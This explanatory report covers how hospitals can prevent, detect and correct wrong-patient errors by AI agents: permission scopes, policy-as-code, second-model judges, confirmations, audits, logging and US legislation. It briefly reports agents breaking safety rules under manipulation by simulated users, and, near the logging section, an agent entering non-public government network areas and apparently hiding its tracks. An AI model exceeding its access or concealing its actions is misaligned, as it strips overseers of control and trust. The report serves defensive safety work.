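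Designers often add a confirmation step. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated customer service conversations, the telehealth agent must identify the patient at the start, even if the caller already has a patient ID. It can help with only one patient per conversation, except for children and elderly parents. Before it books anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. A caller can easily say yes to "Tuesday at ten with Dr Williams" without noticing that the booking is in her mother's chart, so the list should include the patient's full name.

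Even a low error rate adds up over many calls. One of the few estimates of how often people make this mistake is the English ambulance service's figure of about one misidentification in 20,000 contacts, which is probably too low. If an agent matched that rate on the nearly two million calls a year that AWS's figures imply for UC San Diego Health, it would open the wrong chart about 100 times a year. In most of those cases, someone would lose an appointment. A few could be worse. The agent could cancel a cancer referral, or book a visit under the wrong patient, so that the doctor writes it up in that patient's chart and creates an overlay.

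Wrong-patient orders can do the most harm. Weatherford and colleagues mention a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient who was due to have one removed. Agents are likely to increase the number of wrong-patient orders that reach patients if they choose the patient from a list or a typed instruction and place orders without review. They could reduce that number if software supplies the identifier from a reliable source, such as a wristband scan, and a doctor who knows the patient approves each order. A hospital could accept a higher error rate in orders for blood counts than in orders for insulin or chemotherapy, where staff would have to catch nearly every mistake.

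The risk from messages depends mostly on how the conversation starts. When a patient writes through a portal and the agent replies in the same thread, the address is already correct, unless someone else is using the patient's account. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which GPT-4 read messages sent from teenagers' accounts and recognised 76% of those written by a parent or other proxy. GPT-4 disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. Current models would probably do better on both.

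For now, staff decide what to send in most such systems, and they often ignore the AI's drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to read.

Editing can also introduce errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. When they told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they saved effort but ended up with more errors. None of these were wrong-patient errors, but a doctor who asks the model for another change after checking a message should check it again before sending it.

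Replies in a portal thread therefore seem unlikely to produce many more wrong-patient errors than staff make now. Messages that an agent initiates are much riskier, especially when sent in bulk and by text or email. One faulty list can affect hundreds of people within minutes, and the intended patient has no way of knowing that the message went to someone else.

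## Which checks catch an agent acting on the wrong patient?

Any check on patient identity compares the record an agent is about to use with another indication of who the patient should be, such as the chart a doctor had open, the name in a spreadsheet row or the birth date a caller gave. Simple software can catch nearly every mismatch if that reference is right, but it misses the error when the reference names the wrong person, because the record then matches it.

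### Limiting the agent to one chart

The strictest safeguard is to let the agent reach only one patient's records. Many record systems can do this through SMART on FHIR, a standard way for apps to get permission to use FHIR data. When a doctor starts an app from inside the EHR, the EHR can pass it the patient the doctor has selected, according to HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* (2023). (HL7 is the organisation that maintains FHIR.) The app also receives permissions called scopes, which come in three kinds:

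- a patient scope covers only the selected patient's records
- a user scope covers every record that the person using the app can open
- a system scope covers everything the hospital has configured the software to reach, with no user involved

Only a patient scope stops an agent that gets one digit of an MRN wrong, because the server refuses the request when the number belongs to someone else. With a user or system scope, the same mistake opens another patient's chart.

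A patient scope doesn't check whether the selected patient is the right one, so it doesn't help when a doctor starts the agent from the wrong chart. Apps can also start outside the EHR. The software then asks the user to pick a patient, as IGIA's *SMART-on-FHIR Overview* describes, and the user may click the wrong name. Patient scopes also wouldn't have protected the 159 people in the shifted spreadsheet example, because an agent working through that list would need a new permission for each row, and every permission would be valid but for the wrong person.

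A phone agent can't start with access limited to one patient, because it doesn't yet know who is calling. A hospital could have a separate small program with broad access find the record and then give the agent permission for that record only. The agent couldn't open another chart later in the call, but this limit wouldn't catch the error if the program had chosen the wrong record.

*SMART Permission Tickets*, an unofficial draft, proposes something similar for software that runs without a user. A trusted organisation signs a digital ticket naming the patient, the person acting, the data allowed and the app that may use it. The system holding the records checks the signature before granting access. The signature proves that the organisation named this patient, but the organisation may have named the wrong one. A related draft, *Proposal 001* (Mandel, 2026), would let the record holder ask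 for direct contact with the patient first, which could expose a ticket issued for the wrong person.

Any such limit has to be enforced outside the language model. In *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a hospital system in which the software running the agent blocks forbidden actions, so that safety doesn't depend on the model following instructions. They tested only the part that handles the agent's memory. A limit can also have gaps. In CliniCARE-Bench, agents could query the database directly when the one-patient tools fell short, and Scale Labs capped and logged those queries. A hospital that allowed a similar fallback would have to apply the patient limit there too.

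### Comparing identifiers in code

When an agent needs more than one chart, ordinary code can still check before each write that the chart belongs to the intended patient. The evidence suggests that this works much better than telling the agent to be careful.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, gave an agent built on GPT-5 a list of 88 safety rules for working with patient records. Language models had drafted the rules, partly from an automated analysis of possible hazards. The researchers then ran the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and counted runs that broke at least one of 23 rules that code could enforce.

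| How the agent reached the records | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 39% | 64% |
| Eight purpose-built tools | 23% | 59% |
| The same tools, with code enforcing the rules | 0% | 67% |

Enforcement guarantees zero violations because the code rejects any call that breaks one of the 23 rules. The agent also completed at least as many tasks with enforcement as without it, which is the more useful result. Hong and colleagues think this is because a blocked call returns an error message explaining the problem, so the agent can correct itself and try again. Without enforcement, the agent broke a rule in 62% to 78% of runs when simulated users tried to manipulate it into doing so.

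The 23 rules cover much more than identity, so these rates don't measure wrong-patient errors. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models probably break fewer rules.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate the same 88 rules into code. Their rules on patient identity include these:

- The agent can't read clinical data or write to a chart without giving a patient identifier.
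- If a search returns several patients, the agent can only search again until one remains.
- The agent can't write to a chart unless that patient has already come up in the session.
- Each session covers one patient, and the software blocks any call that names another.
- Before any write, the agent has to restate the patient's identity, and the user has to confirm it.

Strict rules can stop a lot of legitimate work. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs through their rules, the software blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs that tried to write anything. Most of those runs were probably for the right patient. The rule requiring the user's confirmation blocked writes most often, and an agent in a recording can't ask for confirmation. The block rate therefore shows how often a live agent would have to stop and ask, not how many errors the rules caught. The researchers,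 who work for the software company Sondera, say that rules this restrictive lead developers to switch the protection off entirely.

Another weakness of the one-patient rule is that it uses the first patient record the agent opens as its reference. If an agent opened the wrong Mrs Garcia's record, the rule would block it from switching to the right one but let it carry on with the wrong one. A better reference comes from outside the agent's session, such as the order, the work list or a wristband scan.

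With the shifted spreadsheet, code that compared names could stop the whole batch at row 41. But it is hard to decide what counts as a mismatch. An exact comparison would raise a false alarm over "Mary E. Smith" and "Mary-Ellen Smith", while a looser one might accept the wrong patient if the names are similar. Matching software has the same trade-off, but this check is easier because it only compares one row with one chart.

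### MedToolFault and MedGuard

An agent can also ask for the right patient and get back someone else's data. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested this along with five other faults in the software that agents depend on:

- the records system no longer accepts the name of a search field
- a request fails temporarily
- results are out of date or incomplete
- results belong to another patient
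- two sources disagree, for example because one holds a preliminary result
- a write times out, so the agent can't tell whether the system saved it

The researchers planted these faults in 255 MedAgentBench tasks, which gave 806 faulty runs for each model under each method, 104 of them with another patient's data. They tested nine configurations of eight small open models. On tasks that a model could complete without faults, it failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time when a fault was planted. A run counted as a success only if the agent answered correctly, made the required changes and made no forbidden ones, such as writing to another patient's chart.

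MedGuard is a program that sits between the agent and the records. It checks which patient each result refers to and, if the result belongs to someone else, fetches the requested patient's data again. When a write times out, it searches the chart for the new entry. On the tasks each model could already do, MedGuard raised the success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Those figures combine all six faults, so they don't show how often it caught results for the wrong patient.

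Zhan and colleagues also compared MedGuard with two simpler remedies. One gave the agent a checklist for verifying the patient's identity, the evidence and the result of each write. The other gave the agent the raw evidence needed for these checks but left the decision to the model. The table shows how often three of the models succeeded when there was a fault.

| Model | No help | Checklist | Evidence only | MedGuard |
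|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

The checklist clearly helped only one of the three models. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained little from MedGuard either. Much stronger models might do better with a checklist, but this is the closest published test of whether telling an agent to check identity is enough. In a separate test that only required reading records, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

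MedGuard made some agents more likely to leave the record in an unsafe state. In 202 faulty runs that required a write, the number that ended this way fell from 67 to 5 for one model and from 36 to 13 for another. It rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. Both are weak models that rarely finished tasks on their own, and MedGuard may have kept them going long enough to make more bad changes.

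MedGuard also assumes that a saved entry becomes visible at once. When the researchers briefly hid each new entry from MedGuard's search, all four models they tested succeeded in 0 of 60 tasks. MedGuard writes again if it finds no new entry, so a delay can lead to a duplicate order. A second program writing to the same chart can also mislead it. Yang and colleagues' design would let only one agent at a time write to a patient's records, which would help with competing writes but not with delayed entries.

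### Match grades and stopping at two

When an agent has only a name and a few details, code needs a candidate patient to compare them with. HL7's *FHIR Specification* describes a match operation that takes those details and returns possible patients, ordered from most to least likely, each with a score from 0 to 1 and a grade. A "certain" match meets the criteria for automatic acceptance. A "probable" match may need a person to review it, and HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* recommends review for any match graded "possible".

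Two settings matter a lot for an agent. The onlyCertainMatches setting makes the server return nothing if several patients might fit. The count setting limits how many candidates the server returns. A developer might set count to one to keep the agent's input short, but HL7 warns that the limit can hide valid matches. The agent would then see only one candidate, like the agents in the Sophia Silva experiment, which nearly always went ahead when the search showed them only the first of two matches.

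Relying on the model to stop isn't safe. Scale Labs found that the 16 systems it tested gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases where they should have deferred. They deferred in only 7.3% to 16.5% of the cases where the record settled the question. More reasoning effort barely changed their accuracy, and systems that ran the same case three times often repeated the same wrong answer. These were questions about medical evidence, not identity, and the newest models in the Sophia Silva experiment stopped every time the search reported two matches. But code can enforce the stop for any model, as Mondl and colleagues' second rule does.

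Stopping to check need not add much work. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients called Maria Garcia, about 17 pairs share a birth date, so an agent that checked only name and birth date would have to stop for about 34 of them. One more question would usually identify the right patient.

A safe agent should stop whenever a second candidate is plausible, even if only one is certain. In the earlier example of the twins, the software gave the woman's own record a 97% chance of being right and her sister's 99.8%. If the server calls anything over 99% certain, the sister is the only certain match. Medplum, which makes software for building health record applications, documents a setting that returns a patient only if exactly one candidate is a certain match. Medplum defines certainty by approved combinations of details, not by scores, so the result for the twins would depend on whether any approved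 combination leaves out the first name. Under HL7's stricter wording, the server withholds the results if there are several potential matches.

It can't stop for a candidate it never sees, which was the problem with the search in the English ambulance case.

### A second model as judge

Rules work best on fields such as names and numbers, but some clues are in ordinary language. For example, a doctor might ask for a scan of "the man with the hip fracture" and the agent might open the chart of a woman with asthma. A hospital could have a second language model check the agent's actions for mismatches like this.

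Ghafouri measured how well such judges work. She began with 193 correct MedAgentBench runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. In 60 of the copies, she replaced the patient's MRN in one request with the MRN of another real patient. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The table compares the average judge, given the full record of each run, with a rule-based checker.

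| Planted error | Faulty runs | Caught by the checker | Caught by the average judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% |
| Value misreported by the agent | 60 | 70% | 49% |
| All eight kinds of error | 416 | 71% | 84% |

The checker and the judges missed different errors, so combining the checker with a majority vote of the six judges caught 97% of errors. Combining judges only with each other helped much less because they tended to miss the same errors.

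Wrong-patient errors were easy to catch in this test because the task identified the right patient, and the judge only had to detect that a request used a different medical record number (MRN). If a doctor's instruction had contained the wrong MRN, every step would have looked consistent with it.

The judges' performance depended heavily on what they could see. Those that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag a faulty one, since "The potassium is 4.1" looks the same whether or not it came from the right chart. Judges that also saw the agent's requests did better but still flagged about 40% of correct runs. False alarms fell to about 7% only when the judges saw what the records system had returned. Adding the agent's written reasoning didn't improve their overall performance.

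### How many warnings would be false

As estimated earlier, only about one in 60 of a judge's warnings would be correct, because wrong-patient errors are so rare. Gemma 3 27B, one of the best judges in the study, caught 85% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% of correct runs. If an agent made errors at the Montefiore rate of 58 per 100,000 actions, the judge would catch about 49 of the 58 and wrongly flag about 3,000 of the other 99,942 actions.

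The same calculation for other judges in the study shows the trade-off.

| Judge | Errors caught | Correct runs flagged | Warnings per 100,000 actions | Warnings that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | about 1,040 | 1 in 25 | 17 of 58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | about 3,050 | 1 in 62 | 9 of 58 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | about 5,050 | 1 in 98 | 6 of 58 |
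| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | about 14,050 | 1 in 250 | 2 of 58 |

These figures are rough. The detection rates cover all eight kinds of error, and most judges would probably do better on wrong-patient errors alone. The false alarm rates come from only 193 correct runs, so a 3% rate is about six false alarms.

A judge might still be worthwhile even if only one in 60 of its warnings is correct. If a member of staff needed a minute to look at each, 3,050 warnings would take 51 hours and find 49 errors, or about an hour per error. By the earlier estimate, clinicians spend about two hours typing for each wrong-patient order they avoid. But a judge like this becomes less worthwhile as the agent gets safer. An agent that made only 2 errors per 100,000 actions would trigger almost as many false warnings, and each error found would take about 29 hours.

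At a rate of 58 errors per 100,000, a judge could flag no more than about 0.05% of correct actions if half its warnings are to be right. Newer and larger models may come closer to that limit, but showing that one meets it would take about 6,000 correct runs without a false alarm.

The rule-based checker looks like a better choice because it caught every wrong-patient error, but the study can't show how often it raises false alarms. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if the checker had already passed it, so the checker couldn't flag a correct run. Comparing two MRNs is unlikely to go wrong, but comparing names and birth dates from real hospital data will sometimes flag a woman who changed her name when she married or a patient whose birth date a clerk mistyped. If such false alarms occurred in 1% of actions, about one warning in 18 would be right, and if they occurred in 0.1%, more than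 one in three would be.

A hospital could use both, with code comparing identifiers on every action and a judge reading only the riskier ones, such as insulin orders. Limiting the judge to 5% of actions would cut its false warnings from 3,000 to 150.

### Asking a person to confirm

Most agents that place orders will probably ask a clinician to approve them. In the Montefiore trial, making clinicians type the patient's initials, sex and age cut wrong-patient orders much more than an alert they could click through. An "approve" button under an agent's proposal is similar to that alert. Having the doctor name the patient before seeing the proposal, as suggested earlier, would be closer to typing the details. Software could then check that the doctor and the agent had the same patient. No one appears to have published a trial of this with agents.

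If the model writes the confirmation message, it may repeat the name from the doctor's request while the order goes to a different chart. The doctor would then see the right name and approve an order for the wrong patient. Hong and colleagues recommend that code decide when to ask for confirmation, and that fixed templates replace the model's own summaries. The template should take the name, birth date and MRN from the chart that will receive the order.

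If an agent asked for confirmation every time, people would learn to say yes without checking. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes software that checks an agent's plan in five steps, covering permissions, evidence, hospital policy, completeness and risk. At the last step, it assigns a human owner and decides whether the action needs sign-off. With such software, a routine blood count might go ahead while a chemotherapy order waited for the doctor to type the patient's details.

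Typing the patient's details works as a check only if the doctor knows who the patient should be. A doctor approving orders for 200 patients from a list would copy the details from the list. Copying would expose a shifted column of MRNs, but code can find the same fault in less than a second.

### Proving who is calling

A phone agent's reference identity is whatever the caller tells it, and the usual questions about birth date and ZIP code are weak evidence. The online identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separately grade how thoroughly an organisation first checked who a person was and how securely that person signs in afterwards. A stronger initial check might include examining an identity document and confirming that it belongs to the person presenting it. A stronger sign-in needs two factors, such as a password and a code from a phone.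 NIST doesn't accept personal facts like a birth date as a secret for signing in.

A patient who contacts the agent through the hospital's portal has already passed an identity check by signing in. Because the portal account is linked to a chart, the agent doesn't have to search and can't pick another patient with the same name. This works only if the account was linked to the right chart. If a clerk linked it to her twin's chart, the agent will open the wrong record every time, and the sign-in will look like very strong proof of identity. Sending a code to the phone number in the chart is even weaker for twins who share a landline, because it proves only that the caller can use that phone.

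Even with strong proof of identity, software still has to find the right record. In HL7's *Interoperable Digital Identity and Patient Matching*, a program asking for a match declares how complete its identity details are. The matching software checks that claim and can warn or refuse if it is false. It could also treat verified details differently from details the caller only stated.

Signing in also helps when someone calls on behalf of a relative. When a mother signs in with her own account, the portal can show the agent which charts she may use, perhaps her own and her daughter's. The agent then only has to choose between those two charts, and it can ask which one she means. The draft for permission tickets also records the patient and the person acting for them in separate fields, although the field for the person acting is optional. The hospital has to recheck these permissions on each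 call, since a parent's right to see a child's chart can end or narrow as the child gets older.

Many patients don't have a portal account, probably including some whose records are hardest to match. A hospital that reserves its best checks for portal users still needs a safe way to handle everyone else, which may just mean a staff member with time to ask more questions.

### Finding an independent reference

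The next table shows which checks would probably catch five mistakes from earlier examples. These are judgements based on how each check works, not test results.

| Mistake | Access to one chart | Comparing identifiers in code | Judge model | Doctor types the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes a digit of the MRN partway through | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| MRNs in a list shift by one row | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
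| Doctor has the wrong chart open | No | No | Only if the request holds a clue | Often |
| Caller's details match her twin's chart | No | Only if it compares first names | Only if the call holds a clue | Not involved |
| Chart contains another person's illness | No | No | Rarely | No |

The checks in code work best when the agent itself makes the mistake and worst when it inherits the mistake, because then every identifier they can compare comes from the same wrong starting point. More checks of the same kind don't help. In the English ambulance case, the tablet, the reception software and the wristband matched because they all used the result of one search.

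A second source is useful if its information would be different when the patient is the wrong one. The granddaughter knew her grandmother's address, and the pharmacist saw an inhaler by the bed that wasn't on the chart. An agent on the phone can ask an open question, such as which doctor the caller last saw, and code can compare the answer with the chart. For an order, the independent source might be a doctor who has just examined the patient. A wristband scan counts as a second source only if staff checked the wristband against the patient and not just against the screen.

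*Assessment of the Use of Patient Vital Sign Data for Preventing Misidentification* explores whether software could use routine vital signs to detect that a patient doesn't match the chart. Pulse and blood pressure change from hour to hour, so they are probably weak evidence on their own. Height and a blood group already on file with the laboratory change far less. These could also expose an overlay, because a new result would contradict an old entry.

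The reference identity also has to be real. An agent that takes it from a note by one of the AI scribes in *One note in three* might compare the chart with an invented name or sex. Software can avoid this by recording where each identifier came from, rejecting any that a model inferred, and counting two identifiers copied from the same chart as one.

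## How would a hospital find such an error, and who answers for it?

Some wrong-patient actions will get past every check, and the hospital has to find them. Its main tool, the retract-and-reorder search, finds errors that clinicians correct themselves. An agent that doesn't detect its mistake won't correct the order, so the search will miss the error. If a doctor notices the mistake and re-enters the order, the search will still miss it if the agent has its own account, because it only matches orders placed by the same user. If the agent works under the doctor's login, the search will find the correction but attribute the error to the doctor.

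A hospital's error count could therefore fall while more errors reach patients. Suppose clinicians place a million orders a year, then hand half of them to the invented agent from the earlier example. The agent makes half as many wrong-patient orders, and staff catch 80% of them.

| | Clinicians place every order | Agent places half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-patient orders | 515 | 387 |
| Found by the retract-and-reorder search | 505 | 252 |
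| Orders that reach a patient | 10 | 31 |

Managers who watched only the middle row would think that errors had halved.

A hospital could widen the search to include any order that one person cancels and anyone re-enters for a different patient within a day. This would catch corrections by pharmacists and by doctors reviewing an agent's overnight work. It would also pick up more coincidences, so staff would have to phone clinicians about a sample, as the Montefiore researchers did. The search would still miss errors that nobody notices.

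### Logs

To find those, a hospital needs to know what its agents did. If an agent uses a doctor's login, the EHR's log may show only the doctor's name, and nobody can pull up a list of the agent's actions. A useful log entry would record:

- the agent and its software version
- the person it was working for
- the patient identifiers it used, and where each came from
- how many candidates its search returned
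- the result of any identity check

The records system should write this log, not the agent, because an agent that has mistaken one patient for another will name the wrong patient in its own account of the call. Bettelheim also mentions a case this summer in which, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government network and appeared to try to hide its tracks.

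With such a log, staff can search for warning signs, such as an MRN that changed partway through a task or a search that returned two possible patients without the agent asking a follow-up question. They can also compare what people asked for with what happened. If a doctor requested a potassium test for Mrs Garcia and no order appeared in her chart, the order may be in someone else's.

### Audits and planted patients

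Auditing random actions is a slow way to find rare errors. At 25.8 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a one-in-four chance of containing even one. Concentrating on risky cases makes more sense, such as patients with a namesake, twins, calls on behalf of relatives, and work lists that someone edited by hand. If such cases made up 2% of an agent's orders but 80% of its errors, about one in 100 of them would be wrong, and a sample of 1,000 would contain around ten errors. A smaller random sample is still useful because the hospital may have guessed wrongly about which cases are risky.

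Auditors also need something other than the chart to compare with, such as the recording of the call or the doctor's original message.

Fictitious patients avoid this problem because the hospital knows the right answer in advance. Staff could create two Maria Garcias with the same birth date, then phone the agent as one of them or ask it to order a test for the other. If the agent made no mistake in 300 such requests, its error rate on cases like these would probably be below 1%. This would not be a good guide to its error rate on ordinary patients, but it would show whether the agent can handle the cases most likely to go wrong. The hospital can repeat these checks whenever the supplier changes the model. It has to keep the fictitious patients out of billing, real laboratory queues and statistics, and their names should look ordinary.

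### Implausible entries and patients' reports

Software can also look for entries that don't fit the patient. According to an older Joint Commission safety bulletin, some records systems can list charts with very similar clinical details under different names, or similar names with different details. A new blood group result will also often expose an overlay, because two Americans picked at random have different blood groups about 70% of the time. But a blood count for the wrong Maria Garcia looks like any other blood count. These alerts also have the same problem with false warnings as the judge models.

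Patients and their relatives may be the best at spotting these errors, because what they know doesn't come from the chart. A man who gets a reminder for a scan he has never discussed with anyone will often ring the hospital. The doctor who ordered the scan should also get a notice naming the patient, since the intended patient gets no reminder and may not know that anything is missing.

Reporting an error is useful only if someone corrects the record. In the English ambulance case, a nurse corrected the address on paper, but nobody changed the computer record. A hospital that uses agents widely could give patients one number to call about identity mistakes, where the staff who answer can change the record.

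### Putting the record right

How easily staff can undo an error depends on how far it has gone. They can cancel an order until someone carries it out. If a nurse has already drawn blood from Mr Brown on an order meant for Mr Ali, the result is Mr Brown's and belongs in his chart. But a doctor or agent waiting for Mr Ali's potassium may act on Mr Brown's, so staff have to contact whoever was expecting the result and place the order for Mr Ali.

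Hospitals can sometimes withdraw an unopened portal message, but with a text or an email they can only ask the recipient to delete it, as the Ontario hospital did. The intended recipient still has not received the message.

Overlays take the most work to correct. Staff can sort the entries using the times of visits, the authors of notes and sometimes the patients' own memories. They then mark the misplaced entries as errors and re-enter them in the right chart, keeping the originals on file so others can see what doctors were reading at the time. The Joint Commission's bulletin lists separating the records among the common problems with health software but gives no method for it.

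Even then, the wrong entry may have led to other actions. Suppose an agent stores a man's asthma code in a woman's chart, as in the copying experiment. A second agent puts "asthma" in her summary, a doctor avoids a beta-blocker because of it, another hospital retrieves the summary, and her insurer receives a claim that mentions the disease. Deleting the code fixes none of this. Staff have to search forward from the moment of the error for:

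- everyone who opened the chart, and every agent that read it
- orders, notes and messages that relied on the entry
- copies sent to other hospitals, insurers and disease registries
- anything an agent stored in its own memory

The last of these is easy to overlook, because the agent could restore the asthma entry months after staff removed it from the chart. The search is quick if the log records what each agent read before it acted. Otherwise, staff have to guess which decisions depended on the entry. Staff also have to check the man's chart, which is missing a record of his asthma attack.

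### Reporting AI errors

Other hospitals can learn from these errors only if someone reports them. In August 2026, ECRI added a way to report AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network. The network, which dates from 1972, is a free and confidential channel for faults in medical technology. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and, if it sees a wider risk, issues a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Hospitals can report near misses too. ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation, which has collected more than eight million reports, so a report of a wrong-patient order placed by an agent could go to either.

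ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are opinions from a small group, and they cover every kind of AI error, not only identity errors. But when a third of such people don't know whether they have seen an error, voluntary reports will miss many errors.

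The National Academy of Medicine commentary of July 2026 proposes that the United States build a national patient safety strategy around AI. Its first two draft conditions for safe care are that safety should be measured automatically, in a standardised way and with public reporting, and that payment, reputation and legal liability should all push hospitals towards safety. The other three concern governance, resources, and solutions designed with patients and frontline staff. The commentary gives no measures or deadlines, and the academy is still collecting comments before it chooses priorities. The useful idea for wrong-patient errors is automatic measurement, because it doesn't depend on someone deciding to file a report.

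### The MATCH IT Act

Congress is considering a narrower measurement, for record matching. Representatives Mike Kelly, Bill Foster and Seth Moulton introduced the *MATCH IT Act of 2025* in March 2025. The bill would give the US health department 180 days to define a "patient match rate" that accounts for duplicates and overlays. Federal officials would also choose a minimum set of patient details that certified records software would have to adopt.

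The bill's 99.9% figure is the match rate that the minimum set of details should make possible. People often describe it as a target, but the bill explicitly says hospitals don't have to reach it. Hospitals and doctors that reached 90% could claim a Medicare bonus, but reporting would be voluntary and the results would not be published. If officials used all the time the bill allows, the bonus could arrive about five years after the bill became law.

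The meaning of 99.9% would depend on the definition. In the Indiana test, more than 99.9% of the matches each algorithm declared were correct, but one algorithm missed over a third of the true matches. The bill would require counting both duplicates and overlays, which would stop officials from using only the more favorable figure. The bill's stated findings are weaker because they repeat Black Book's figure of $1,950 per inpatient stay.

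Mark Warner and Jim Banks introduced the Senate version in August 2026. *Warner, Banks Introduce Bill to Better Match a Patient* (2026), from Warner's office, quotes Terri Ripley, chief information officer of the orthopaedic practice OrthoVirginia. Her relative was having cancer treatment and went to the emergency department of the same hospital system, where staff had no record of the cancer. The release lists Verato and Imprivata, which sell identity software, among the bill's endorsers. According to Digital Health Insights' *The MATCH IT Act is back* (2026), the text has changed little since a 2024 version died without a vote, but supporters now present it as a precondition for AI in healthcare. Better matching would give agents more accurate charts, but it wouldn't stop an agent from opening the wrong chart.

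The Senate bill, the *Patient Matching And Transparency in Certified Health IT Act of 2026*, went to the health committee. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists the House bill as still in committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### The argument over a national number

The MATCH IT Act does not address the larger question of whether every American should have a health identifier. Congress ordered one in 1996 in HIPAA. Two years later Ron Paul, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced language that blocked funding for it, and Congress has renewed the ban nearly every year since. The version for fiscal 2020, section 510 of *P.L. 116–94* (2019), bars the Department of Health and Human Services from adopting any final standard "until legislation is enacted specifically approving the standard". The House has voted twice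 to lift the ban, but the Senate has not agreed.

The American Civil Liberties Union and FreedomWorks, a conservative campaign group, made the privacy case for the ban in a 2019 letter, *Maintain Unique Health Identifier Funding Prohibition in FY 2020 Labor-HHS Appropriations Bill*. The 1996 law still orders the department to adopt an identifier, so they feared that lifting the ban could let officials create a national medical ID without another vote. They warned that a single number could help federal agencies, including the police, track people and reach their medical records. They also gave examples of officials handling health privacy badly, including a proposed rule that would have let police see patients' records without consent. According to Health Data Management, people particularly feared an identifier based on social security numbers.

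Patient ID Now, a coalition of health organisations, wants Congress to drop section 510 from the fiscal 2027 spending bill. According to a summary by AMIA (2026), the association of medical informatics specialists, the coalition says the section's ban contributes to medical errors, higher costs and privacy risks, because poor matching can expose one patient's information to another. In a letter about the 2026 bill, the coalition argued that the ban had stifled progress for more than 25 years.

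The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The ACLU and FreedomWorks pointed out that the ban doesn't stop officials from studying patient matching, which weakens the coalition's argument that repeal would let them explore solutions. But the ban also doesn't stop Congress from approving an identifier with the strict privacy rules the two groups want. Congress has neither repealed the ban nor approved an identifier. Meanwhile, matching companies use data from credit agencies, which isn't obviously better for privacy than an identifier.

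English experience suggests that a patient number would prevent many matching errors, since false matches of intensive care patients were mostly among records without one. It would also help agents, because code can compare two numbers more reliably than two spellings of a name. It would not help when a doctor starts an agent from the wrong chart, and a number attached to the wrong person can make an error look certain, as with the 75-year-old in the ambulance case, who had a stranger's NHS number on her wrist.

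### The rules that already apply

From January 2026, the two-identifier rule for US hospitals is NPG.01.01.01, which requires a hospital to have a process to identify patients correctly "when providing care, treatment, and services". A barcode satisfies the rule if it contains two identifiers. OR Manager (2025) reports that the new chapter of goals added no requirements. The *2026 Laboratory National Patient Safety Goals* still use the old number, NPSG.01.01.01, for laboratories.

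The rule makes the hospital responsible for identifying patients and doesn't specify who or what must do it, so it seems to cover an agent that pulls blood orders from a list as much as it covers a nurse. The Joint Commission also expects hospitals to have procedures for responding to failures, which might include protecting other patients and preserving the facts for analysis. Every 18 months, they must choose a high-risk process and look for ways it could fail, and a hospital could choose the way its agents select patients.

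HIPAA's privacy rules require a hospital to verify the identity and authority of anyone it doesn't already know who asks for a patient's information. The rules don't prescribe a method, so asking for a birth date and ZIP code can be enough. If the hospital gives the information to the wrong person, it must generally notify the patient within 60 days, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. An exception covers a staff member who opens the wrong chart in good faith and doesn't go on to use or share the information improperly. The exception is written for people working under the hospital's authority, and it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent.

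The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes two relevant kinds of software from that category. The first is administrative software, including appointment scheduling, so the FDA generally doesn't regulate booking agents. The second is software that gives clinicians recommendations and lets them check the reasons. An agent that places orders without asking anyone doesn't fit the second description well, but that doesn't automatically make it a device. Both exclusions depend on what the software is for, not on how well it identifies patients.

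In the European Union, data protection law requires hospitals to keep personal data accurate and lets patients have mistakes corrected. A hospital has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Software with a medical purpose is usually a medical device. The AI Act requires logging and human oversight when AI in such a device counts as high-risk, but these requirements don't yet apply to medical devices.

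### Who is answerable

None of these rules settles who pays when an agent's identity error harms a patient. Bettelheim notes that providers could face major lawsuits if an agent contributes to a bad outcome. In the United States, state law governs most such cases, and liability generally depends on whether the doctor or hospital took reasonable care. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence.

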